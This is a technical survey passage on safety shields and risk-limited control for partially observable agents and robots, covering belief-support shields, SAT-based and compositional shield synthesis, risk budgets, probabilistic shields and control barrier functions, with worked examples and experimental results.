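An agent can satisfy a hard constraint without achieving anything, as when the robot at the door avoids collisions by looking forever. Junges and colleagues therefore also consider reach-avoid requirements, which require the agent to reach a goal with probability one and a forbidden state with probability zero. The winning region for such a requirement contains only supports from which some path leads to the goal without leaving the region.

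Even when a shield leaves a path to the goal, the agent may never follow it. Junges and colleagues prove that a shielded agent reaches the goal with probability one if its policy is fair, meaning that at any support the agent visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. A policy that gives every allowed action a positive probability at every step is fair, and so are most reinforcement learning policies. A stored point-based policy generally is not, because it always takes the same action at the same belief. With such a policy, the shield still prevents harm, but an engineer must check separately that the agent reaches the goal. Even for a fair policy, the theorem sets no limit on how long reaching the goal takes.

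Avoiding harm and reaching a goal also differ in what an agent can achieve with certainty. Belly and colleagues prove that if policies can bring the probability of avoiding harm arbitrarily close to one, then some policy avoids harm with probability exactly one. The same does not hold for reaching a goal. Suppose the robot succeeds only if it goes through a clear door or detours around a blocked one. It can bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to one by waiting until one kind of reading, clear or blocked, outnumbers the other by a larger margin, but no policy succeeds with certainty. The robot can be certain of avoiding a wrong choice only if it never chooses, in which case it does not succeed either.

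### Why the computation is hard

Deciding whether a given support belongs to the winning region is EXPTIME-complete, both for avoiding harm and for reach-avoid requirements. The problem is in EXPTIME because the belief-support model constructed above can be built in exponential time and then solved in time polynomial in its size.

The lower bound on the time needed to compute a shield comes from games in which the agent cannot see the full state. A hard constraint forbids any chance of harm, however small, so we can treat each outcome as an opponent's choice instead of a random event. These games can encode every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. A polynomial-time method for computing shields would therefore solve all those problems in polynomial time, which is known to be impossible. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger took the result for avoiding harm from earlier work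 on these games and extended the argument to reaching a goal.

They also show that a safe policy can need an exponential amount of memory. In their example, the agent enters one of n loops and cannot tell which one it is in. The loops' lengths are the first n primes. Each step either moves the agent forward in its loop or returns it to the start, which it recognises.

- At the last position of loop i, action i causes harm.
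- A special action, "exit", is safe only at the last position of a loop.

After j steps in a loop, the agent can safely take action i if j is not a multiple of the length of loop i. When j is a multiple of all the lengths, every numbered action might cause harm, and "exit" is the only safe choice. The agent must therefore count up to the product of the lengths. With ten loops, the model has only 131 states, but any safe policy needs at least 6.5 billion memory states.

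### Growing a region without listing the supports

Many practical problems have much simpler safe policies. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) uses a SAT solver to search for them. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. In the basic version, the policy has no memory and chooses actions from the latest observation alone. Finding such a policy is NP-complete, which is still hard in the worst case, but SAT solvers often handle such problems well.

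The conditions refer to individual states and observations, so the solver never has to list the supports. One set of variables records which actions the policy may take after each observation, and another records which states it may reach. The main conditions are:

- The policy has at least one action for every observation.
- If it may reach a state, it may also reach every possible successor of that state under its actions.
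- It never reaches a forbidden state.
- Every state it may reach has a path to the goal.

This formulation assumes that the state determines the observation. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) describes how to convert a model with noisy observations to this form by making the latest reading part of the state. For example, a blocked door becomes two different states, depending on whether the latest reading was clear or blocked.

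Junges and colleagues turn the search for one policy into a way of growing a whole region.

1. Find a memoryless policy that wins from some support not yet in the region.
2. Add that support to the region. All its subsets are winning too, so one support of 30 states covers about a billion others.
3. Add a shortcut to the model, meaning a new action that stands for following this policy from then on. The shortcut counts as reaching the goal from states where the policy wins, and as harm elsewhere.
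4. Search again, and stop when the solver finds no new support.

For example, a maze has a passage along the top and three corridors leading down from it. The middle corridor ends at the goal, and the outer two end in forbidden cells. The robot cannot tell the corridors apart. If it starts in an outer corridor, it must go up, but later it must go down the middle corridor, where it receives the same observation. No memoryless policy can do both, so the first search finds a policy that starts from the top corners. The second finds one that goes up and then takes the shortcut.

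The region is valid after every round, so an engineer can stop the search early and still have a correct shield, although a shield with a smaller region blocks more actions. Even when the search ends by itself, it may miss supports that need more complicated policies. To save space, the program stores only the largest supports it has found. A shield can test a new support by checking whether a stored one contains it.

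Junges and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on one core of a laptop, with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The table shows the larger of the two versions of each problem.

| Problem | States | Supports | Supports in the region | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a good rock and avoid bad ones | 816 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 753 |
| Cross a grid with limited fuel | 302 | 7.4 × 10^19 | 2.1 × 10^8 | 3 |
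| Evade a faster robot | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10^11 | 4.2 × 10^11 | 613 |
| Keep away from patrols | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 745 |
| Intercept a robot before it escapes | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10^10 | 9.2 × 10^4 | 116 |
| Cross a grid with hidden traps | 65 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 3.8 × 10^14 | 30 |

The method finished on all 12 versions. Model checking the full belief-support model, even in a compressed form, finished on only three, and it ran out of time or memory on all six versions in the table. The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. The grid with hidden traps has only 65 states, but most of them look the same to the agent, so it has as many belief supports as the patrol problem with 13,021 states.

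Junges and colleagues then let an agent choose at random among the actions the shield allowed. The agent never entered a forbidden state and always reached the goal, although often after many steps.

More recent work also computes only part of the region. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) looks for winning supports around states from which an agent that could fully observe the state could satisfy its task. It then rewards the planner for reaching beliefs with as much probability as possible on one of these supports.

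### The shield at the door

No reading at the original door removes either state from the support. After 100 consecutive clear readings, the probability of a blocked door is about 4 × 10^−96, but "blocked" is still in the support, so the shield forbids going. The robot therefore detours at once and earns 2 instead of 2.73.

Over 1,640 runs, the shield prevents one collision on average but lowers the total reward by about 1,200, even after counting the avoided collision penalty of 1,000.

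The result depends on which errors the sensor can make, not on how often it makes them. The table compares the original sensor with three others. "False clear" is the probability of a clear reading at a blocked door, and "false blocked" is the probability of a blocked reading at a clear door.

| False clear | False blocked | Best reward without the shield | Best reward with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
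| 10% | 10% | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 0 | 3.44 | 2.00 |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 4.60 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 10% | 4.60 | 4.60 |

With the last sensor, a clear reading proves that the door is clear, so the shield lets the robot go and the hard constraint does not reduce performance. With the third sensor, the best unshielded policy collides only once in two million runs, yet the shield makes the robot detour every time. This kind of shield is therefore most useful when observations can completely rule out the dangerous states, or when the task has an alternative route that is always safe.

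In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) measured how cautious such shields are on four problems. They placed a belief-support shield in front of a controller trained by reinforcement learning and counted a run as stuck if the shield blocked every action.

| Problem | States | Observations | Result with the belief-support shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 82 | 82 | About 97–99% of runs finished safely and none got stuck |
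| Crossing a grid with obstacles | 50 | 3 | 98–99% of runs got stuck |
| Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway | 16 | 16 | No winning support, so almost all runs were blocked from the first step |
| Crossing a grid with limited fuel | 344 | 29 | Too many supports to compute a shield |

On the cart, the observations almost identify the state, so the supports stay small. The aircraft has as many observations as states, but its camera-based perception makes too many kinds of error for the supports to stay small. If the aircraft might be about to leave either side of the runway, it would have to steer both ways at once. Scarbro and Mangal point out that the shield treats a state with probability 0.49 the same as one with probability 0.0001. Shields that used the probabilities let some taxiing runs finish safely, but many still failed.

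Between 1% and 2% of the runs on the obstacle grid failed despite the shield. Scarbro and Mangal computed the shield from a single estimate of the sensor's error rates but varied those rates in the tests, which may explain the failures. The guarantee holds only if the shield's model includes every error the sensor can make.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

Shields are especially attractive in reinforcement learning because an unshielded agent usually has to cause harm before it can learn to avoid it. In a 2023 study, Carr and colleagues combined the shields of Junges and colleagues with five learning algorithms on six grid problems. The program tracked the support and removed blocked actions before the agent chose. Each shield took at most a few minutes to compute.

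The table gives the number of violations for one algorithm, REINFORCE, averaged over the six problems. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

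The zeros follow from the theorem, so the results for learning speed and for removing the shield are more informative. The agent had come to rely on the shield and committed many violations when it was suddenly removed. When the program instead applied the shield with a gradually falling probability, the agent occasionally took an action the shield would have blocked, received the penalty, and learned to avoid that action. Gradual removal prevented most of the violations but did not guarantee safety.

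The shield often sped up learning too. On the grid with hidden traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield. With the shield, it reached the goal after about 47 steps on average, so it received useful rewards much earlier. Giving an agent the belief support as an extra input also helped it learn, but did not prevent violations.

The shield helped only a little in the problem where the agent evades a faster robot. An agent moving at random reached the goal in about 1% of runs without the shield and 8% with it. Many of the collisions that the shield prevented were very unlikely, so an unshielded agent could take those risks and earn a similar average reward. Carr and colleagues note that a shield could even reduce performance in such cases.

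### Building a shield from smaller ones

The number of supports can double with each additional state that looks the same to the agent, so splitting a model into parts can save a lot of computation. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) does this in four steps.

1. Divide the states into groups that together cover the whole model. A grid, for example, can be split into quadrants.
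2. Build a submodel for each group. Include the states just outside the group that the agent can reach in one step, and let the submodel end there.
3. Compute a shield for each submodel, treating every forbidden state in it as forbidden, including those just outside the group.
4. At run time, track the part of the support that lies in each submodel, and allow an action only if every shield allows it.

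If the robot might be in either of two quadrants, each quadrant's shield checks the possible positions there. Every possible next state lies in at least one submodel, so at least one shield would block a step into a forbidden state. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu use this to prove that no sequence of allowed actions leads to harm.

The theorem does not show that an allowed action always remains. One shield may allow only a move to the left and another only a move to the right, so together they leave no allowed action. The robot can also get stuck on the slope. Suppose one submodel covers the top and another covers the slope and the door. The first submodel ends as soon as the robot reaches the slope, so its shield lets the robot start down. On the slope, the second shield blocks the only available action. The theorem still holds, but the robot is already rolling and cannot stop and wait.

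Overlapping submodels can prevent this. If the second submodel also covered the top of the slope, its shield would already block the robot there. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu extend submodels backwards in a similar way when they add the requirement to reach a goal. If a submodel has no goal, they also give it a local goal of reaching a neighbouring submodel that leads towards the final goal.

The experiments divided the trap and fuel grids into quadrants. The evasion and interception problems used 16 submodels, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's. The time limit was 100,000 seconds.

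| Problem | States in the full model | Time for one shield (seconds) | States in a submodel | Total time for all submodels (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden traps, 8 × 8 grid | 65 | 18 | 37 | 5 |
| Hidden traps, 16 × 16 grid | 257 | 6,314 | 101 | 1,504 |
| Hidden traps, 20 × 20 grid | 401 | Timed out | 145 | 1,605 |
| Limited fuel, 16 × 16 grid | 4,609 | Timed out | 1,235 | 860 |
| Evasion, 8 × 8 grid | 10,368 | 1,510 | 2,501 | 213 |
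| Interception, 16 × 16 grid | 49,235 | Timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 |

The largest model of known size that the new method solved has 49,235 states, just under five times as many as the largest that a single shield could handle. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude, which is more than the reported state counts show. They also solved a larger evasion problem, but do not give the size of its full model.

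Learning agents had no violations with either kind of shield. During learning, 75% of runs succeeded with the combined shields, 90% with a single shield and 25% with none. After learning, 95% succeeded with the combined shields, 95% with a single shield and 40% with none. The unshielded agent's violation counts are identical to those in the 2023 study, but that study averaged over six problems and this one uses four, so the comparison may not be entirely like for like.

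The method also depends on a good division of the model, which the researchers chose by hand. They suggest that a program could instead look for groups of states with few transitions between them.

### Shields for fuel and battery charge

A battery-powered robot must never run out of charge between charging stations. A limit on its expected total consumption would not ensure this. An engineer could make the battery level part of the hidden state and use an ordinary shield, but this would multiply the number of states by the number of levels.

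In *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023) compute a threshold for each belief support and action. The shield allows the action only if the current resource level is at or above the threshold. For example, if an action uses two units of a robot's charge, and the robot might then need up to three more to reach a charging station, the threshold is five. The thresholds also ensure that the robot can still reach its goal with probability one. The method assumes that the robot can measure its charge exactly, but a sensor with a known maximum error is enough if the robot uses the lowest level consistent with the reading.

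Ajdarów and colleagues combined the shield with POMCP, an online planner that chooses each action by simulating many possible futures. In their test, an underwater vehicle had to reach a goal despite currents and a noisy position sensor. Without the shield, the vehicle avoided running out of energy in 61% of runs on an 8 × 8 grid and in only 6% on a 20 × 20 grid. With the shield, it never ran out on either grid, and it reached the goal in 98% of runs on the smaller grid and 87% on the larger one. The shield for the larger grid took about eight minutes to compute, and planning each action took 34 seconds instead of 29.

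The shield helped less in a 22,434-state model of an electric car in Manhattan. Without the shield, the car ran out of charge in 1% of runs and reached its destination in 56%. With the shield, it never ran out of charge but reached its destination within the time limit in 50% of runs. The unshielded planner had found a faster route with a small risk of running out of charge, and the shield blocked that route.

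## Run-time checks that allow a small probability of harm

A shield based on belief supports makes the robot detour even after 100 clear readings, because it treats every nonzero probability of a blocked door alike. A less strict safety layer uses the probabilities in the belief and tolerates a small risk. The simplest kind sets a limit δ on each decision. At belief b, the probability that action a leads straight to a forbidden state is

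r(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) · Σ_s′∈F T(s, a, s′)

and the layer blocks a if this exceeds δ.

Suppose the limit at the door is 0.001. When clear readings outnumber blocked ones by three, the probability of a blocked door is 1/730, or 0.00137, so the layer blocks "go". The robot takes its next-best action, another look, which is worth 8.59 instead of 8.62. If the new reading is clear, the probability falls to 1/6,562 and the robot may go. From the even belief, the check lowers the average reward from 2.73 to 2.71 and the collision risk from 1 in 1,640 to 1 in 14,800. The belief-support shield removes the risk but lowers the average reward to 2.

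### Thresholds learned from recorded decisions

Someone has to choose the limit and decide which probabilities it applies to. In *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023), an expert writes the form of a rule and a program fills in the numbers. In one of the paper's problems, a robot drives along a path with eight segments, each of which is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The robot cannot see how obstructed the segments are, and there are 3^8 = 6,561 possible combinations. It repeatedly chooses one of three speeds. A higher speed earns more reward but makes a collision more likely. The method has four steps.

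1. The expert writes a template, such as "drive fast exactly when the segment is clear with probability at least x₁, or heavily obstructed with probability at most x₂". The expert can also add firm requirements, such as x₁ ≥ 0.9.
2. A planner drives the robot, and the program records each belief and the action chosen there.
3. A logic solver picks x₁ and x₂ so that the rule meets the firm requirements and agrees with as many of the recorded decisions as possible.
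4. At run time, the planner chooses only among the actions that the rule allows at the current belief.

A threshold fitted this way describes what the planner usually did, which may not be safe. At the door, the optimal robot's records show "go" when the probability of a blockage is 1/730 and "look" when it is 1/82. For the template "go exactly when the probability is at most x", any x from 1/730 to just below 1/82 fits these records equally well. If the expert also required x to be at most 0.001, the program would flag every recorded "go" as a violation, because 1/730 is greater than 0.001.

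The method is best suited to catching occasional mistakes. Mazzi and colleagues added it to the online planner POMCP, which they deliberately ran with a bad search setting or too few simulations. The shield prevented some of the resulting errors and raised the planner's total reward. They did not test a stored point-based policy, but the method needs only pairs of beliefs and actions, which such a policy also produces.

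In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a threshold without tracking a belief. They train a model to predict, from recent observations and actions, how likely each candidate action is to cause a safety violation soon. The controller discards the actions whose predicted risk exceeds a limit and takes the best of the rest. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. A simple threshold check needs a fallback like this because at some beliefs every action may be too risky.

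Liu and colleagues tested the controller on simulated patients with diabetes, whose meals it could not observe. It chose an insulin dose every three minutes for 14 days. Blood glucose stayed in the target range 82.0% of the time for adults and 71.6% for adolescents, higher than with a belief-based planner in both groups. Each decision took 4.4 milliseconds, compared with 61.9 for the planner. But adolescents had dangerously low glucose less often with the planner. The risk model is learned, so the threshold does not guarantee any particular level of safety.

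### From a limit per decision to a risk budget

Mazzi and colleagues state that their limit applies to one action from the current belief, not to a sequence of actions, so risk can accumulate. A controller that acts every three minutes makes 6,720 decisions in two weeks. If each decision had an independent failure risk of 0.001, the probability of at least one failure would be 99.9%. In the door example, the check with a limit of 0.001 leaves a collision risk of 1 in 14,800 per door, or 6.5% over 1,000 doors and 49% over 10,000.

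A per-decision limit can also be stricter than a limit on the whole run. Going at a lead of three has an overall risk of 0.00061, which is within a run limit of 0.001, but the check blocks it.

A risk budget directly limits the total probability of harm over the whole period of use. The safety layer starts with an allowance Δ, subtracts the risk r(b, a) of each action taken, and blocks any action whose risk exceeds what remains. The probability that harm ever occurs is at most the expected sum of the risks taken, and that sum never exceeds Δ.

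Suppose a robot has a budget of 0.001 for a working day with many doors. Going at a lead of four uses 0.000152, so the robot can do this at six doors. It then has 0.0000856 left and must wait for a lead of five, which uses 0.0000169 each time. After five more doors, it needs a lead of seven. The layer becomes stricter during the day even though the doors are no more dangerous. An engineer could avoid this by dividing the budget among the expected number of doors.

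Simple subtraction slightly overstates the risk. If an action has risk r and the agent survives it, the runs that ended in harm no longer matter for later decisions. The remaining budget can therefore be

Δ′ = (Δ − r) / (1 − r)

The difference is negligible for the door, but for a budget of 0.5 and a risk of 0.3, the remainder is 0.29 instead of 0.2.

A budget can also account for observations that lead to safe behaviour. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) does this for models whose state the agent can see. It attaches to the state a safety level q, the highest probability of harm still allowed from there.

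1. Before the agent starts, compute for each state an upper bound β(s) on the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from it. For an unsafe state, β is 1.
2. Set q to the limit for the whole run.
3. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a level α(s′) to each possible next state. Each level must be at least β(s′), and their average, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed q.
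4. The level assigned to the state that actually follows becomes the new q.

The average level can never rise, and the level is 1 in an unsafe state, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most the initial q. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove this and show that the method loses little reward compared with the best policy that meets the limit, provided the bounds β are tight. The bounds must not be below the true probabilities. Ordinary value iteration that starts from zero approaches these probabilities from below, so stopping it early would make the shield unsafe.

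The same accounting applies at the door if we treat each belief as a state. A robot that starts with a level of 0.00061 can assign 0 to a blocked reading, after which it detours, and 0.00122 to a clear one. Its level rises to 0.00135 at a lead of two and to 0.00137, the level "go" requires, at a lead of three. Because 0.00061 is below 0.001, a robot with a limit of 0.001 for the run may go at a lead of three.

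With this flexibility, the rover could again drive into a tunnel after observing rocks. To provide protection after every observation, an engineer can require that no level rise unless harm has already occurred.

### Looking ahead with stored costs

Budgets and thresholds both fail if they count only immediate harm. Suppose again that the agent must release a lock before it can stop the faulty machine, and that two steps remain before the machine is destroyed. A one-step check lets the agent run the machine for one more step, after which it is too late to stop it.

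The layer can catch this by storing estimates of future harm next to the reward values. For each of several plans, the engineer computes a vector κ whose entry κ(s) is the probability of harm if the agent follows the plan from state s. The lowest probability among the stored plans at belief b is

M(b) = min over κ of Σ_s κ(s) · b(s)

For an action a, the layer adds the immediate risk to the risk that remains afterwards:

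M(b, a) = r(b, a) + (1 − r(b, a)) · Σ_o Pr(o | b, a, no harm) · M(b_ao)

Here b_ao is the belief after action a and observation o, given that the action caused no harm. In the machine example, the plan "release, then stop" has a harm probability of 0 when two steps remain and 1 when only one remains. Running for another step therefore gets a value of 1 and is blocked by the layer, while releasing the lock gets 0. A search several steps deep applies the same formula repeatedly and uses the stored vectors only at the leaves of the search tree.

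Every vector describes a plan the agent can follow, so M can overestimate but not underestimate the lowest achievable risk. Sparse sampling therefore makes the layer too cautious, which reduces reward but not safety. This holds only if the engineer computes κ without discounting and over the whole period of use. Cutting plans off after a few steps would leave later harm out of the estimate.

Undurti and How introduced a check of this kind for constrained POMDPs in 2010. Before the agent starts, their method computes a conservative policy that keeps the cost low. At run time, it searches to a fixed depth from the current belief, uses that policy to estimate the cost at the edge of the search, and discards branches that would break the constraint. It then chooses the remaining branch with the best reward. They applied the method to a team of human and robot first responders in a city, and its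 policies were comparable to those of an offline constrained solver.

The only evidence for the method is that example. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* warns that earlier methods, including this one, may return suboptimal policies or violate the constraint.

Repeating the check with a fixed limit does not control the total risk either. At each of 1,000 doors, "go" might have a risk just below 0.001 and leave a completely safe way to continue, so every check would pass while the total risk grew. To limit the risk of the whole run, the layer must combine the lookahead with a budget for total risk.

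### Planners with a chance constraint

A planner can also build the risk limit into its search for the best reward, instead of checking actions chosen by another policy. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived the quantity that such a planner needs, the execution risk. This is the probability that the agent will violate a safety constraint at the current step or later if it follows a given policy:

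risk(b) = f(b) + (1 − f(b)) · Σ_o Pr(o | b, π(b), safe so far) · risk(b_o)

Here f(b) is the probability that the state is forbidden now, and the next beliefs b_o are computed assuming that the agent has stayed safe. Without this assumption, the planner could count the same failure twice. If a robot falls into a hole with probability 0.1 and stays there for two steps, adding the failure probabilities at the two steps gives a risk of 0.2, although the robot falls in only 10% of runs. The algorithm searches forward through the beliefs the agent can reach and finds an optimal deterministic policy for a fixed number of steps.

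Searching under a chance constraint is difficult because the planner cannot judge an action in isolation. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) explains that, in models with visible states, the best action depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy. A risky shortcut may be acceptable if the agent drives carefully afterwards. Earlier algorithms needed strong heuristics or could handle at most a few million states.

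Later planners estimate the risk by simulation. CC-POMCP (2018) extends POMCP to problems with a limit on expected cost. It subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight when the estimated cost exceeds the limit. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* addresses continuous problems in which both the reward and the constraint can depend on the belief.

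ConstrainedZero (2024) comes closest to storing a risk estimate next to the reward. It trains a neural network offline to take a summary of a belief and return a suggested action, an estimate of future reward and an estimate of the probability of failure. At run time, a tree search improves these estimates and picks the highest-value action whose estimated failure probability is below an adjustable threshold. Unlike a correctly computed set of κ vectors, the network can underestimate risk, so the threshold alone does not guarantee that the policy is safe.

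### What a probabilistic shield can guarantee

A shield has a harder task than a planner because it must work with a policy supplied by someone else. It observes only the actions the policy takes in the current run, but a limit on the probability of harm covers all possible runs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies the consequences of this, assuming that the agent can see the state and that the model is known.

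The paper first shows that a common kind of shield, the δ-shield, is unsafe. It blocks an action if the action's lowest achievable probability of harm is too large a multiple of that of the safest action in the same state. In one example, the agent passes through two states. In each, it can choose a risky step, which causes harm with probability 0.1, or a risk-free step. A final step then causes harm with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The total probability of harm is 0.19 if the agent takes one risky step and 0.271 if it takes both.

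Suppose the limit is 0.2. In either state, the risky step raises the lowest achievable risk from 0.1 to 0.19, which is less than double. A δ-shield that allows the risk to double would accept both steps, and the policy would exceed the limit. A correct shield needs a record of the first step to determine whether to allow the second.

Memory alone does not solve the problem. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states for which no shield can do both of the following:

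- make every policy safe
- leave every policy that is already safe unchanged

In an example where the probability of harm may be at most 0.5, a run goes left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes harm. A policy that chooses the harmful action on only one side, whether left or right, has a risk of 0.5 and meets the limit. A policy that chooses it on both sides always causes harm and so exceeds the limit.

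When the run has gone left and the agent proposes the harmful action, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. Allowing the action on both sides would let through the policy that always causes harm, but blocking it on one side would interfere with a policy that was already safe. A hard constraint avoids this conflict because it rules out the harmful action on both sides.

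The impossibility also applies to POMDPs, because a model with visible states is a POMDP in which every observation reveals the state. An engineer must therefore choose which guarantee to give up. Heck and colleagues describe several options.

- An optimistic shield assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible in the runs that did not happen. It leaves every safe policy unchanged but also lets some unsafe ones through. In the example, it allows the harmful action on both sides.
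- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those runs. It makes every policy safe but blocks much more than necessary.
- A saturated shield divides the permission in advance, for instance by allowing the harmful action only on the left. It makes every policy safe, and no further policy could be allowed without breaking the limit.

To approach a saturated shield, the method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and adds recorded decisions one at a time. Each decision consists of a history and the action proposed there. After each addition, a program computes the highest probability of harm under any policy the shield allows. If this exceeds the limit, the program removes the addition, so every shield in the sequence is safe.

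The shield can also learn while the agent is in operation, but only if it stays fixed within each run. Heck and colleagues show why updating it at every step fails, although doing so would let the shield immediately allow an action that passes the test.

1. The run goes left and the agent proposes the harmful action. Adding this permission to the initial shield gives a worst-case risk of 0.5, which is within the limit, so the updated shield allows the action.
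2. In another run, again starting from the initial shield, the agent goes right and proposes the harmful action there. Adding this permission also gives a worst-case risk of 0.5, so that shield allows the action too.
3. Each updated shield is safe if it applies to all runs. But the procedure uses one shield on the left and a different one on the right, so the agent causes harm in every run.

The same mistake can occur in any safety layer that recalculates its risk allowance from the current observations as if no other observations had been possible. The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this mistake because the agent assigns levels to all possible next states before it learns which one follows.

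Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a small corridor, a power-management problem and two drone problems. The table gives the results for an agent that ignores safety, with a limit of 0.2. Each cell shows the probability of harm, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The second column is for a shield that allows only the safest actions, and the third is for a δ-shield that limits the difference in risk instead of the ratio.

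| Problem | No shield | Safest actions only | δ-shield | Shield updated between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0.125; 74% | 0.125; 94% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.062; 87% |
| Smaller drone problem | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% |
| Larger drone problem | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% |

The δ-shield exceeded the limit in two of the four problems, where it never intervened. In the larger drone problem, it allowed more actions than the new shield and stayed within the limit, though it had no guarantee of doing so. The new shield handled at least 700 decisions per second and needed at most 500 MB of extra memory. Its main weakness is that it needs a lot of data, because its permissions are specific to particular histories. Heck and colleagues recorded a million steps for the version built in advance.

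These methods would be harder to apply to a stored POMDP policy, because the shield would have to work with histories of actions and observations and would need the lowest achievable risk at every belief. No algorithm can compute that risk for every POMDP, but the shield would still be safe if it used an upper bound from a stored safe plan instead.

### Correcting a continuous control

Some robots choose from a continuous range of movements rather than a short list of actions. Their safety layer can change the speed or direction slightly instead of blocking the movement. Control engineers often do this with a control barrier function, which restricts movement towards danger more tightly as the danger gets closer.

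Suppose a robot moves along a line at speed u and must stay below position 10. Let h be its distance from this boundary. For noisy motion, engineers can use the function B = 1/h, which grows without limit as the robot approaches the boundary, and require its expected rate of growth to stay below some increasing function of h. If that function is h itself and the motion noise is 0.01, the condition becomes

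u ≤ h³ − 0.0001/h

At a distance of 1, the robot may approach at a speed of almost 1. At a distance of 0.1, it must stop, and if it is any closer, it must move away. If the robot always satisfies the condition, it never reaches the boundary.

This calculation requires the true position. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) extends it to a robot whose belief consists of many sampled states, or particles. A belief is in the safe set if a large enough share of its particles has stayed out of the forbidden region since the last measurement. Between measurements, the safety layer repeats four steps.

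1. Move every particle according to the motion model and record the smallest distance h that it has had since the last measurement.
2. Rank the particles by this smallest distance, with the safest first.
3. Select the first p = (N + 1)(1 − δ) particles, rounded up, where N is the number of particles and δ is the risk allowed until the next measurement.
4. Find the control closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition for each selected particle.

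The last step is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Suppose there are 2,000 particles on the line and δ is 0.01. The layer selects 1,981 particles and ignores the 19 least safe. If the selected particle nearest to the boundary is at a distance of 1 and the robot proposes a speed of 5, the layer lowers the speed to about 1.

The choice of p comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the ranks of samples. If the true state and the 2,000 particles are independent draws from the same distribution, the true state is equally likely to have any of the 2,001 ranks. It is therefore among the first 1,981 with a probability of at least 99%. The check uses the smallest distance over the whole interval because a robot could be safe with 99% probability at every moment and still be likely to enter the forbidden region at some point.

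For a period with M measurement intervals, the guarantee is that the robot stays safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^M. This falls quickly. With δ = 0.01 and five measurements per second, it is 61% for ten seconds. To guarantee 99% for the whole ten seconds, an engineer would set

δ = 1 − 0.99^(1/50) ≈ 0.0002

Conformal prediction needs at least (1 − δ)/δ particles, about 5,000 in this case. The theorem also assumes that the quadratic program always has a solution and that a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. The second assumption is strong because a measurement that indicates danger can suddenly make the ignored particles the most likely ones. Vahs and colleagues report that they did not observe this in their experiments.

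The full system has three parts: a reference controller that steers the average particle towards the goal, a learned controller that seeks informative measurements, and the safety layer. It was tested on two problems. In the one-dimensional problem, the robot gets its best measurements at the edge of the forbidden region. In the two-dimensional problem, it measures only its distance from an antenna. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of 100 simulated runs of each problem that reached the goal, stayed safe and did both, in that order. CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW are online planners with a limit on expected cost, run here with a planning step of 0.1.

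| Method | One-dimensional problem | Antenna problem |
|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW | 52; 86; 47 | 0; 100; 0 |
| CPFT-DPW | 66; 79; 56 | 0; 99; 0 |
| Reference controller | 51; 100; 51 | 53; 37; 33 |
| Reference and safety layer | 51; 100; 51 | 5; 98; 5 |
| Reference and information seeking | 100; 3; 3 | 97; 41; 40 |
| All three parts | 99; 100; 99 | 95; 98; 95 |

In the antenna problem, adding the safety layer to the reference controller raised the share of safe runs from 37% to 98%, but the robot then rarely reached the goal. It was too uncertain about its position to pass the forbidden region safely, and nothing made it reduce that uncertainty. The information-seeking controller fixed this but was unsafe without the safety layer. The comparison with the two planners is less informative because they limit an average cost based on the distance to the forbidden region, not the probability of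 entering it.

A third simulation used a robot that can locate itself only by bumping into walls. Vahs and colleagues had to allow a 10% risk per interval, because with a stricter limit the robot would not have moved from its initial belief. This guarantees only a 0.5% probability of staying safe over ten seconds. With the best settings, the robot stayed safe in 97% of runs, so the bound was very loose here.

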